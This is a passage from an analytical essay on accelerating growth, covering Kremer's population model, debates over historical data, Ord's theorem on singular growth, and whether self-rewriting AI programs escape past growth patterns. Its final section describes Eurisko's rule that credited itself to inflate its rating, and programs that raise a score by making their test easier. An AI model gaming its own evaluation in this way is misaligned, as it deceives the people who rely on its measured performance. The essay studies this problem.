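Kremer also tested the model on places that had lost contact with each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised sea levels and cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from one another. If population drives technology, the largest region should have advanced the furthest by 1500, when European ships restored contact.

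The Old World, with the most land, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia. Tasmania came last. Its people lacked boomerangs and stone tools with handles, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of getting this ranking by luck is 1 in 24. On Flinders Island, which is smaller still, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

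This is suggestive, but there are only a few regions and they differ in more than size. For example, a larger landmass has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could put the regions in the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, far below the estimated 0.36.

### How much of the record is guesswork

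Any account of these accelerations depends on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel examined these estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found very little support for a long acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC ultimately come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

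Using another dataset doesn't help much, because the best-known ones share their sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*, traces some of the borrowing. For the centuries before 1500, the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Kremer used the same atlas. Brad DeLong took his population figures from Kremer, and Hanson took most of his figures from DeLong, so Hanson and Kremer fitted different curves to many of the same guesses.

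Garfinkel also fitted the population figures up to 1700 with a curve in which the growth rate is proportional to population raised to a power b. Exponential growth corresponds to b = 0 and Kremer's simple model to b = 1. The estimate of b lay between about −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth. Garfinkel concluded that a single jump around the Industrial Revolution is at least as consistent with the evidence as a long acceleration.

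Christiano replied that assuming steady growth before 1700 leads to strange results. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate would imply 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much. But he accepted that the argument depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. If that estimate is wrong by half, output might only have doubled by 1500, and the same calculation gives a plausible 100-fold growth.

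He put more weight on the period after 1500, when the data are better. His list of doubling times goes from 600 years to 200, 100 and then 40, which looks more like a gradual acceleration than a jump. A model with separate modes also has more parameters, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would look gradual too. He added that the figures for 1500 to 1800 are still partly guesses, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World's population an unusual boost.

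Roodman objected to the focus on b = 1, since the model has output reaching infinity in finite time for any b above zero. He estimated b at about 0.55 for world product since 10,000 BC. But when he fitted his model only to the data up to 1700, it gave about a one in ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. This weakly suggests that the Industrial Revolution brought something more than the earlier feedback between people and ideas. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who had relied on the accelerating pattern in his own writing, called the fit reasonable but ambiguous.

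Garfinkel also argued that, even if the data were perfect, the model might stop predicting acceleration if one of its key parameters came from recent data. For example, the figures for the US economy put φ at −2.1, which gives a feedback strength of −2.1 + 3, or 0.9, and growth slows. However, land's share of production matters just as much. Kremer also considers a version with capital in which land accounts for only a tenth of production, so that 1% better technology supports 10% more people. With the same φ, feedback strength is then 7.9.

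He also suggested a thought experiment, though he called it unfair to Kremer, about a much larger Earth in 10,000 BC with as many hunter-gatherers as there are people today. With φ = 1, their technology would improve by the same percentage each year as ours does, without schools, writing or laboratories. With φ a little below 1, it would improve faster, because the easy discoveries would still be ahead of them. Most people would find that hard to believe, which is probably the best reason to think θ has risen a great deal since then.

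Roodman pointed out that economists usually count institutions and culture as part of technology. A larger population would try out more ways of organising society, just as it would try out more tools, and some of those societies would be better at finding and spreading ideas. If so, population growth may have caused meta-level innovations as well as object-level ones.

### What started farming and industry

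Even from a perfect record of growth rates, we couldn't tell what caused the accelerations. A long, smooth acceleration could come from Kremer's feedback or from a steady stream of better methods. A sudden jump could come from one new method or from the economy growing large enough to make some other change possible.

Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but Hanson thought it implausible that writing had caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote was little use to farmers. He thought people had gradually learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. By the structure test, this is an accumulation of object-level innovations. The larger population that followed then added more inventors. If Hanson is right, the shift to farming, one of the greatest accelerations in history, was not caused by a new meta-level innovation.

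Hanson explained industry differently. He argued that a scientific way of thinking had appeared in many times and places and hadn't been particularly useful by itself. He guessed that the important change was the formation of networks of specialists, who could learn from colleagues in the same subject wherever they lived. He had earlier contrasted these networks with the older way seeds and tools spread, from place to place among less specialised people. He noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The economy later reached the same 15-year doubling time, though he thought this supported his idea only weakly.

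A network of specialists changes how people spread improvements, so it passes the structure test. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore both attributed the rise of industry to a meta-level innovation, but they disagreed about which one. Hanson added that such networks couldn't form until the economy was large and dense enough, which it became mainly through better farming and trade. So the meta-level innovation was partly a product of earlier object-level ones.

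In Garfinkel's summary, the economic historian Robert Allen argues that the Industrial Revolution began because expanding trade had made wages in England unusually high, while coal was unusually cheap. This made it worth inventing labour-saving machines, which had not been worthwhile where labour cost almost nothing. On this account, organised research, a meta-level innovation, became worthwhile only after the Industrial Revolution had started, and then helped to sustain growth that would otherwise have faded.

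Kremer thought both kinds of cause were possible. He thought it plausible that research productivity had risen around 1800 because society had changed, which would be a rise in θ. Or inventors might have discovered a group of related inventions that made one another easier to find, which would be a temporary rise in φ. In statistical tests, he found a break in 1800 when he used data only up to 1960, but not when he used the whole period.

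### Experiments on evolution

Nobody can rerun the Industrial Revolution without its scientists, but biologists can test a meta-level innovation such as sex by letting microbes evolve with and without it. Without sex, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and the descendants of one often displace those of the other. Mating can combine both mutations in one genome, and it can separate a helpful mutation from harmful ones.

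In 2016 the biologists Michael McDonald, Daniel Rice and Michael Desai reported that yeast adapted faster in populations that mated from time to time than in populations that reproduced only asexually. This is better evidence that sex speeds up evolution than any fossil is. It doesn't show how much difference sex made a billion years ago, or how long the speedup lasted.

It is harder to tell whether evolution can become better at evolving through selection for that ability. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful variation that offspring can inherit evolvability. Akst's *Evolvability, observed* describes a long-running experiment in which the most successful strains of the bacterium *E. coli* were those with the greatest potential to adapt further. But Wagner (2022) wrote that there was still little experimental evidence on whether natural selection favours evolvability itself.

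*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports a three-year experiment on a bacterium that can live in two forms. One makes cellulose and forms a mat on the surface of the liquid, and the other makes none and lives among the first. The researchers required each lineage to switch between the two forms repeatedly. They started every round from a single colony, so each switch needed a new mutation. If a lineage failed to produce the right form in time, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.

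They ran four groups of eight lineages. One group died out when every lineage failed. In two others, the winners had lost genes that repair DNA, which raised their mutation rate across the whole genome about 300-fold. That helped them switch, but a high mutation rate everywhere also damages genes that work well.

The fourth group evolved a more precise solution. After dozens of switches, its surviving lineages had come to rely on a stretch of seven DNA letters near the start of one gene. Bacteria sometimes copy such a stretch twice by mistake. The extra copy disables the gene and so produces the mat-forming form. Losing the copy restores the gene and the other form. In bacteria with several copies, these mistakes were about 10,000 times as frequent as in the ancestor, while the mutation rate elsewhere had not changed. Mutations of this kind were associated with a fall in the extinction rate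 from 26% to 10% per switch.

Barnett and colleagues then tested 32 lineages that started with one extra copy. They made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only a day for each switch. Every lineage that made the first switch by losing the copy died out at the second. After ten switches, the survivors had gained an average of eight copies, and some had as many as sixteen.

Yudkowsky claims in *Life's Story Continues* that a meta-level change dies out unless it also helps its bearers within about two generations. The bacteria met that condition, since every mutation on the way to the new mechanism spread because it produced the form that was useful at the time. Several of these mutations also made the cell read the gene more actively, which happened to make copying mistakes more likely.

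But the condition turned out to be less restrictive than it sounds, because when several changes are equally good in the short run, selection can favor the one that helps evolution in the long run. Many different mutations could produce the form the bacteria needed. Some destroyed the machinery for making cellulose, which worked for one round but killed the lineage in the next. Others were easy to reverse. Both kinds gave individual cells the same advantage, so which kind prevailed depended on which lineages survived the following rounds, many generations later.

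In 2008, one of Yudkowsky's readers suggested something similar, mentioning the very high mutation rate in the poison genes of cone snails. Another reader argued that faster evolution brings an early benefit in any case, because it helps an animal's offspring keep ahead of its parasites.

The bacteria mostly got better at returning to two forms they had already found, so it is less clear how far they had improved their search for new solutions. But when a mat-forming lineage switched by changing the number of copies, it picked up an additional mutation in 21% of cases, compared with 6% when it switched in some other way. Some of these mutations were useful, and two of them together raised one form's fitness by about 40%. Barnett and colleagues suggest that bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt to everything else.

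The mechanism evolved in only one of the four groups, and under conditions that the researchers call contrived. They decided which lineages died, and if they hadn't replaced those lineages, all four groups would have died out early. The same two challenges also kept recurring, so past switches were a good guide to the next one. Disease-causing bacteria face something similar as they move from host to host and have to evade each immune system, and their genomes contain many mutation-prone stretches of the same kind.

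## One-off and sustained feedback from a product to its improver

The bacteria's search for new forms kept producing changes that improved the search. More often, a product improves its improver only once, which raises output without changing the shape of the growth curve.

### A tower of improvers

Suppose the chair workshop makes 100 chairs a week. One employee looks for better ways of making chairs. A second employee looks for ways to speed up the first one's search, but nobody improves the second employee's methods. (This is Engelbart's scheme of A, B and C activities with nothing above C.)

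Let A be the number of chairs a week, p the speed at which the first employee raises A, and q the speed at which the second employee raises p. Then

dA/dt = p and dp/dt = q

Since q is constant, p rises in a straight line and A rises as a quadratic. If A starts at 100, p starts at 2 and q is 0.2, then after t years

A = 100 + 2t + 0.1t²

The total number of chairs the workshop has made grows as t³. In general, with k levels of improvers above the product and a fixed top level, weekly output is a polynomial in t of degree k, and total output is one of degree k + 1.

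This is weaker than it sounds, because the growth rate of any polynomial falls towards zero. When t is large, a polynomial of degree k grows at a rate of about k/t a year. Even with ten levels of improvers, the workshop would be growing by only about 1% a year after a thousand years.

Now suppose the owner spends part of the workshop's revenue on equipment for the second employee, so that q = 0.002A. It starts at 0.2, as before, but rises with output. The two equations combine into

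d²A/dt² = 0.002A

Exponential growth at rate g satisfies this equation if g² = 0.002, so g is about 4.5% a year. The table gives weekly output with and without the link.

| Years from the start | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top level fixed | 100 | 180 | 450 | 1,300 | 4,500 |
| Product helps the top level | 100 | 188 | 680 | 6,335 | about 555,000 |

In the first row, growth rises from 2% a year to 3.3% in year 20, then falls to 1.7% in year 100 and 0.9% in year 200. In the second row it climbs towards 4.5% and stays there. One link from the product to the top level raises long-run growth more than any number of added levels, although after 20 years the two workshops' output differs by only 8 chairs.

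The earlier examples in which the workshop improved by 2% a year already included such a link, because the number of chairs added each year rose with output. The link must also be proportional for growth to be exponential. If q rose with the square of output, growth would be singular.

### A bond and a compiler

Yudkowsky explained the difference between one-off and sustained feedback in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson. He imagines a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. When urged to try compound interest, the friend buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and plans to spend the $500. His cumulative earnings now grow by $100,500 a year instead of $100,000, but they still grow linearly.

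The friend then offers to buy a $100 bond every year. If these also pay 5%, his income rises by $5 every year and his total earnings grow quadratically, like the output of a tower with a single improver. To get exponential growth, he has to reinvest the interest. With $100,000 in bonds at 5%, and 80% of the interest going into new bonds, his holdings grow by 4% a year and double in about 18 years.

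Yudkowsky's test for a strong feedback loop is to add to the stock from outside and see how the rate changes. Suppose the friend unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he buys one $100 bond a year regardless, the windfall doesn't change his future income from bonds. If he invests half of any money he finds, his income rises by $250 a year, and some of that increase leads to further income.

Feedback can also be sustained but weak. If the friend invests 0.1% of everything he earns, his income grows exponentially, but at 5% interest it takes about 14,000 years to double.

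Yudkowsky compares the single bond to an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can carry out and makes them run faster. Programmers can run the compiler on its own code to make it faster too, but it still translates programs in exactly the same way, so running it on itself again changes nothing.

He also considered a compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every possible improvement, so a faster version would find more of them. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, and each later pass adds a fifth as much as the one before, the total gain goes from 20% to 24%, 24.8% and 24.96%, and never passes 25%. Programmers can repeat this feedback loop as often as they like, but it has only a level effect.

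Nuclear physicists use the multiplication factor to tell whether a repeated process of this kind dies out. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the factor is the average number of further splits each split causes. The equivalent number for the compiler is 0.2. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes how Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first reactor in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium until the factor could exceed 1. The factor reached 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, a single split would have led to about 1,700 splits in total before the reaction stopped.

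A factor above 1 gives exponential growth. This threshold is lower than the one for feedback strength, above which the growth rate itself rises. The speed of growth also depends on how long each round takes. At a factor of 1.0006, doubling takes more than 1,100 rounds, so an average round in Fermi's reactor must have lasted about a tenth of a second. If the rounds had been a hundred times shorter, the intensity would have doubled about once a second.

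Yudkowsky warned that an AI improving itself would be less regular than a reactor, because it can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time. He thought an average multiplication factor might still be a useful idea. A reader objected that an atom can't split twice either, so a chain reaction is more like a forest fire in dry weather, which lasts only as long as its fuel.

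### Engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them

Tim Tyler, a reader, had argued that Moore's law already involved this kind of feedback, because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky applied his test by asking how much chip progress would slow if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they got the computing power but not the knowledge behind it. He guessed that the doubling time would be 19 months in the first case and 17 in the second, instead of 18.

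Ten years of Moore's law, at 18 months per doubling, makes computers about 100 times as powerful. If that speeds up progress by only 6%, as Yudkowsky guessed, the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to computing power is about 0.01, so this path adds almost nothing to feedback strength.

Jed Harris, who had worked at Intel, replied that the effect was large. The slowest paths on a chip limit its speed, and engineers find them by simulating the chip's physics. Better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Harris estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, engineers could complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster.

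But the number of transistors on a chip depends on how small manufacturers can make them, and manufacturers learn to shrink them largely through physical experiments. Harris assumed, conservatively, that faster computers would not speed this up at all. Intel would then have far more designs to choose from, and probably much more radical ones, but no more transistors to build them with. His estimate is compatible with faster computers having only a small effect on Moore's law in its usual form, but not with Yudkowsky's view that computing power hardly limits the engineers' work. Yudkowsky replied that he had had no idea the engineers relied so heavily on physical simulations.

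Harris also mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Much of the gain from faster computers had therefore gone into keeping up with harder designs. This kind of feedback can be essential without causing acceleration. Chip progress would slow badly without it, even though it isn't visible in a chart of steady growth.

Yudkowsky contrasted engineers who use computers with engineers who run on them. He imagined an economy in which everyone is an upload, a human mind running as software, and the chips they run on come from the economy's own factories. Robots and sensors improve at the same pace as the chips, so the uploads can also run experiments faster. He called this "not the tiniest bit realistic", and it left out what he found most interesting about AI, the possibility of smarter minds rather than faster ones. But the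 scenario easily passes his test. If someone gave the uploads chips from six doublings ahead, their economy would grow 64 times as fast in calendar time.

### Replacing the calendar with the product

Moore's law gives computer speed as a function of time, s = R(t). But the passing of years doesn't improve chips, and research does. Yudkowsky therefore supposed that speed depends on y, the total time that the researchers have experienced while working, so that s = R(y). For human researchers, y and t rise together, and past data on chips fit both versions equally well. For uploads, experienced time passes at the speed of the computers, which gives

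dy/dt = R(y)

He described the general step as taking a process y = F(t) and rewriting it as dy/dt = F(y), so that the accumulated product replaces time as the input to F. If someone earns a steady amount c each year, then y = ct, and the same step gives dy/dt = cy, which is compound interest.

If computer speed doubles with every 18 months of experienced research, this is Solomonoff's speed explosion with a different starting interval. The doublings take 18 months by the calendar, then 9, then 4.5, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. (If speed rises smoothly instead of jumping at the end of each interval, infinity comes after 26 months.)

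The series shrinks because every doubling takes the same amount of research. If later doublings need more research, the series can grow despite the feedback. Two rows of the table apply estimates from Bloom and colleagues to a technology that speeds up its own researchers. Their estimates of 1−φ are 0.2 for chip density and 3.1 for the US economy.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Months taken by the first four doublings | What happens |
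|---|---|---|
| The same | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.3 | Infinite after 36 months |
| 1.15 times (chips) | 18, 10, 5.9, 3.4 | Infinite after 42 months |
| 2 times | 18, 18, 18, 18 | Exponential growth |
| 4 times | 18, 36, 72, 144 | Growth slows |
| 8.6 times (US economy) | 18, 77, 331, 1,418 | Growth slows sharply |

Growth accelerates if each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last. When λ is 1, this is the same as the condition that λ + φ is above 1.

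In the fourth row, human researchers working at a constant speed would have needed 18, 72, 288 and 1,152 months. The uploads are much faster, but every doubling still takes them twice as long as the one before. Even when returns are less than proportional, the version with feedback can outgrow the original. For example, y = √t becomes dy/dt = √y, whose solution, y = t²/4, starts below √t but soon overtakes it. Yudkowsky told Hanson that the version with feedback would be slower in such cases. He may have been thinking of its percentage growth rate, which does fall towards zero.

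Yudkowsky's example of a slowdown is a decade in which chips stop improving until researchers make a difficult breakthrough. R(y) is then flat for ten years of experienced time. Uploads who think 64 times as fast as people would get through those ten years in about eight weeks. But if no amount of research led to better chips, R(y) would stay flat, and Yudkowsky accepted that the system could remain stuck for a billion years.

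### Hanson's objection

Hanson replied in the comments, reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, that "recursive" could mean either accelerating growth or a loop of factors that each help the next one grow. The first meaning leaves open whether uploads improving their own chips are recursive, and the second leaves open whether the loop accelerates growth. Hanson knew of loops that did not accelerate it. He called the upload model "extremely stark" because it left out parts that even the simplest standard growth models contain.

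Yudkowsky answered that he meant neither. He used "recursion" to mean the change from F(t) to F(y), which separates two versions of the same system and need not cause acceleration. He expected most AI programs to fail to take off. Hanson didn't see how to apply this to realistic economies with many variables, or where to draw the line between a tremendous effect and a fractional one.

Five days later, in a post called *What Core Argument?*, Hanson broadened the objection. He wrote that dozens of factors in a real economy develop together and many of them speed each other up, yet the usual result is exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model that includes only two of these factors and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can produce infinite growth. To accelerate growth in a real economy, a feedback loop would have to be "much stronger than contrary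 muting effects".

Hanson was right about the logic. The economy with machine tools and home computers has such a loop, and its growth rises to a new rate and stays there. His objection also weakens the upload model as a forecast, because Yudkowsky avoided bottlenecks in factories and experiments only by assuming that everything else in the economy would speed up along with the researchers.

It is less clear why many loops should add up to exponential growth, since their combined feedback strength would have to be almost exactly 1. In Jones's model, steady growth comes instead from the rising number of human researchers. But this explanation fails if the researchers are a product of the technology, as the uploads are.

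Yudkowsky did not deny that diminishing returns exist, but he argued that they wouldn't set in near the human level, because human thinking has many visible flaws that a designer could correct. He wrote that people spend most of their effort on false leads, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom, and guessed that scientific thinking could be at least a thousand times as fast without them. Hanson replied that he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Visible flaws show that there is room for improvement, but they are little help in estimating how much research each improvement would take, which is what the table above depends on.

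### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In both Yudkowsky's uploads and the economists' models, growth that is faster than exponential is also singular, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time. If dA/dt = kA^r, this happens for any value of r above 1. Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth can be faster than exponential without being singular.

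Ord lets the speed of improvement be any positive function of A, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to grow from a starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if t* is finite. For example, t* is 1 when f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, but infinite when f(A) = A log A.

In the second case the growth rate is log A, which rises forever, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. If A takes a year to go from 10 to 100, it reaches 10,000 the next year, 100 million the year after, and 10 million billion the year after that. The number of zeros doubles every year, but A is still finite in every year.

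A feedback strength above 1 doesn't always make A reach infinity in finite time. For A log A, the feedback strength is 1 + 1/log A, where log is the natural logarithm. It is 1.43 when A is 10 and 1.07 when A is a million, and keeps falling towards 1 without reaching it. Growth accelerates the whole time. A would reach infinity in finite time if the feedback strength stayed above some fixed number greater than 1, such as 1.01.

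Ord suggests that such an equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same suggestion in 2003, and preferred this form because it avoided infinite knowledge, which he found hard to explain in a finite world. But even a slight tendency for researchers to duplicate each other's work, or for ideas to get harder to find, would change the result. Ord says this case would be little more than a footnote if feedback were instantaneous.

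### Why generation time matters

Ord calls the time for one pass around a feedback loop the generation time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl builds up in steps. An AI company may need months to train a model before that model can help build the next one.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each pass takes one year and adds A² to A. Over the first five years, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. In the continuous version, where dA/dt = A² and A also starts at 1, A becomes infinite at the end of the first year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

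The stepwise version never reaches infinity, however large the gains become, because only a finite number of passes fit into any finite time and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if passes become shorter, as long as their length stays above some minimum, such as one second.

For singular growth, infinitely many passes must fit into a finite time. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth pass and ΔAₙ the amount it adds. Ord's theorem states that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

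- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

Both conditions are necessary. If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many passes are complete by any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed ceiling even after infinitely many passes. When both conditions hold, A exceeds every finite level within a finite time, the sum of the times for all the passes.

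The uploads meet both conditions, because the lengths of their rounds (18 + 9 + 4.5 + …) add up to 36 and their speed doubles each round. The compiler fails the second condition, because its gains never add up to more than 25%. Fermi's reactor would fail the first condition even with unlimited uranium, because its rounds stayed about the same length.

The total time can be infinite even if the time per pass shrinks towards zero. If the passes take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total grows without limit, but if they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 years and so on, it comes to about 1.64 years. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec had found the same difference in a similar model, where each generation of machines does its work in a time inversely proportional to its speed. Growth in that model becomes infinite in a finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if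 it is only n times as fast.

A large surplus on one condition can't make up for even the smallest shortfall on the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the fourth pass, after a little over two years, produces a number with 620 digits, yet growth is not singular. In the second, the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, and A reaches infinity after about 100.6 years, though six months earlier it has gained only about 530.

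The label can also mean little in practice. In this pair, the process that never reaches infinity is far faster for the first hundred years. Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on what happens as A or time goes to infinity, and that real growth would run into limits first. He hopes the distinction remains useful before growth reaches those limits.

### What a minimum generation time would do

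Ord thinks a minimum generation time is an especially likely limit. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way of training models takes months. An AI program can redesign the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But these fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower parts change too.

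Suppose that every generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, and that AI does a growing share of the work of building the next one. If a generation takes 12 months at first, capability grows by 10% a year. As that time falls to one month, growth rises to 214% a year, and during this period it is faster than exponential. If the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before, until the system approaches some ceiling on capability.

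The models in which software or chips reach infinity within a few years use continuous equations. Ord's argument changes little about their early behaviour when each pass through the feedback loop is short compared with the time over which capability changes, much as sound engineers can ignore the separate steps in a microphone's howl. The approximation fails near the date of infinity, because whole generations of research would have to happen within days, and later within seconds. The date is better read as a time by which some limit must have begun to constrain growth.

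The theorem also makes forecasts from a short record less certain. Suppose capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month. Capability would then grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date, though an economist who saw only the first three months might conclude that growth was heading for infinity. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the equation, nobody can confirm or rule out singular growth from a limited stretch of data. He still counts a measured feedback strength above 1 as some evidence for it, and suggests that AI companies report their generation times.

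Doubling times would not work as a substitute, because in the series 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the time A takes to double shrinks towards zero even though every pass takes a full year.

Whether growth is faster than exponential can also depend on how capability is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, measured by the odds of winning, so the same programs have improved exponentially in strength. Singular growth is harder to remove by changing the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

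A scale with a maximum does remove it. A machine that succeeds 99% of the time makes one mistake in 100 tasks on average, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time makes one in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of tasks between mistakes is infinite, but the machine has only become reliable at those tasks. Ord thinks this could happen with the time horizon, a widely used measure from the research organisation METR of the length of task an AI model can complete with a certain reliability. A model with an infinite time horizon would never fail at tasks like those in the test, but it could still be worse than people at other kinds of thinking.

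Ord does not conclude that growth without a singularity would be slow or safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and had no other effect, the growth curve would keep its shape, but a decade of progress would happen every year.

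## Whether the distinction survives when a system improves itself

In Ord's equations, as in the economists', a technology and the research that improves it are separate, even when one feeds into the other. Yudkowsky argued that a program able to rewrite all of its own code would end that separation. If he was right, sorting such a program's innovations into object-level and meta-level would be pointless, because each would be both.

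### The merging argument

Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* contains an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past optimisers, such as natural selection and the human brain, improved their products while staying almost unchanged themselves.
2. A program that can rewrite all of its own code has no fixed part that does the optimising.
3. Whenever such a program improves itself, it also gets better at making improvements.
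4. So the two levels merge, and past growth curves, which came from nearly fixed optimisers, stop being a guide to the future.

The conclusion rests on the same step as Yudkowsky's model of uploads. He wanted to chart a process's output against the optimisation (roughly, the research) put into it, instead of against time. If the product does the research, growth over time can look completely different even though the returns to research are no higher than before.

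He thought a weak program that rewrote itself would achieve nothing, "like telling a chimpanzee to rewrite its own brain". He also called the argument an analogy that could support qualitative predictions at best.

He did answer the objection that each equal step of improvement might take exponentially more rewriting than the last. He replied that natural selection worked on our ancestors with roughly constant force, and that the steps towards human intelligence don't seem to have taken exponentially longer.

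That reply supports a weaker conclusion than an explosion. In the idea equation, steady gains from constant effort mean that φ is 0. If the same held for a program that did all its own research, with λ equal to 1, its feedback strength would be 1 and it would grow exponentially. The reply would support a rising growth rate only if our ancestors' minds had improved faster and faster under constant selection. Yudkowsky thought that they might have, but fossil skulls record only brain size, so they can't show how well those brains worked.

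### Past improvers did not stand still

People today have much the same brains as the first farmers, but a scientist also relies on schooling, writing, computers and arguments with colleagues. The first premise is true if the optimiser is the brain alone. But if the optimiser includes everything that helps to find improvements, people have been rebuilding it for thousands of years.

The growth record fits the second description better. Growth has accelerated enormously since farming began, while the part Yudkowsky calls protected stayed the same. Past growth curves therefore already include feedback from products to the people who make them.

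Companies are another example. In the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (Hanson and Hanania, 2023), Hanson argued that firms are already a kind of superintelligence but improve only slowly. A firm can replace its staff, machines and research department, and can even change how it decides on changes, so it can change almost all of its structure.

Yudkowsky's essay suggests the reply that people overlook the brain because it is always there. Telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would not make them scientists. The self-help books of the twentieth century have not turned an ordinary reader into Albert Einstein either, although only a few minor genetic differences separate the two. A firm that reorganises its employees still can't redesign how they think.

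The chimpanzees show that science needs human brains, but the same kind of test shows that it needs other things too. Improvement would also become very slow without writing, or without the engines that power factories and transport. When several things are all indispensable, improving only one soon stops helping.

The comparison with Einstein is better evidence, because he had roughly the same books and colleagues as other physicists of his time. It suggests that better brains would speed up research, at least where progress is limited by thinking. They would help less where a shortage of physical supplies, such as silicon for a factory, is holding up the work.

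The first premise therefore holds in a narrower form. One essential part of every human improver has stayed nearly fixed, and an AI might be able to change the corresponding part of itself.

### What a self-rewriting program leaves fixed

Yudkowsky accepted that a self-rewriting program would still depend on a computer's machine code and on the laws of physics. He did not count these as a protected level in the important sense, because they do no optimising. A reader of Hanson's blog asked why a computer's unchanging hardware should not count as a protected level when the brain's does. The best answer is probably that a brain's wiring affects which ideas occur to its owner, while a processor runs good and bad designs alike.

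But a program's goal, its data, the time its experiments take and the test of whether a change counts as an improvement may also stay fixed. The test is the hardest of these to dismiss because it determines which variants the program keeps, which makes it part of the optimising even if the program freely rewrites everything else.

Suppose the owner of the chair workshop lets the employees change anything except the testing machine, which measures only how much weight a chair can hold. The employees will make stronger and stronger chairs until eventually nobody can lift them, and better methods would only make this happen sooner.

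Letting a program change its own test causes a different problem, since the easiest way to get a higher score is to make the test easier. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat ran into a version of this problem around 1980 with Eurisko, a program that applied hundreds of rules of thumb. Some of the rules were for inventing new rules, and Eurisko could apply them to themselves. Each rule had a numerical rating, which rose when the rule contributed to a valuable discovery.

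One of Eurisko's new rules soon reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. He eventually protected a small core of code so that the program could not change it.

In theory, a program could safely change even its own test. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces today's self-improving programs back to the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the new version would serve its goal better. It could therefore change its test only after proving that the change was an improvement by the old standard.

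*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) points out that most changes a program might make to itself cannot, in practice, be proven beneficial. For example, a new tool for testing code might improve the program's performance in one setting and worsen it in another, and the only way to find out is to try it. Practical self-improving programs therefore rely on experiments, and somebody outside the program has to decide what counts as success.

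A defender of the merging argument can reply that a fixed goal need not slow progress. A program whose goal is to prove theorems will not run out of theorems, and the goal doesn't limit how cleverly it looks for proofs. This is a good reply about goals but a weaker one about tests, which are usually crude substitutes for the goal. A program can reach the top score on a test, or learn the test's quirks, when it could still get much better at the goal itself.

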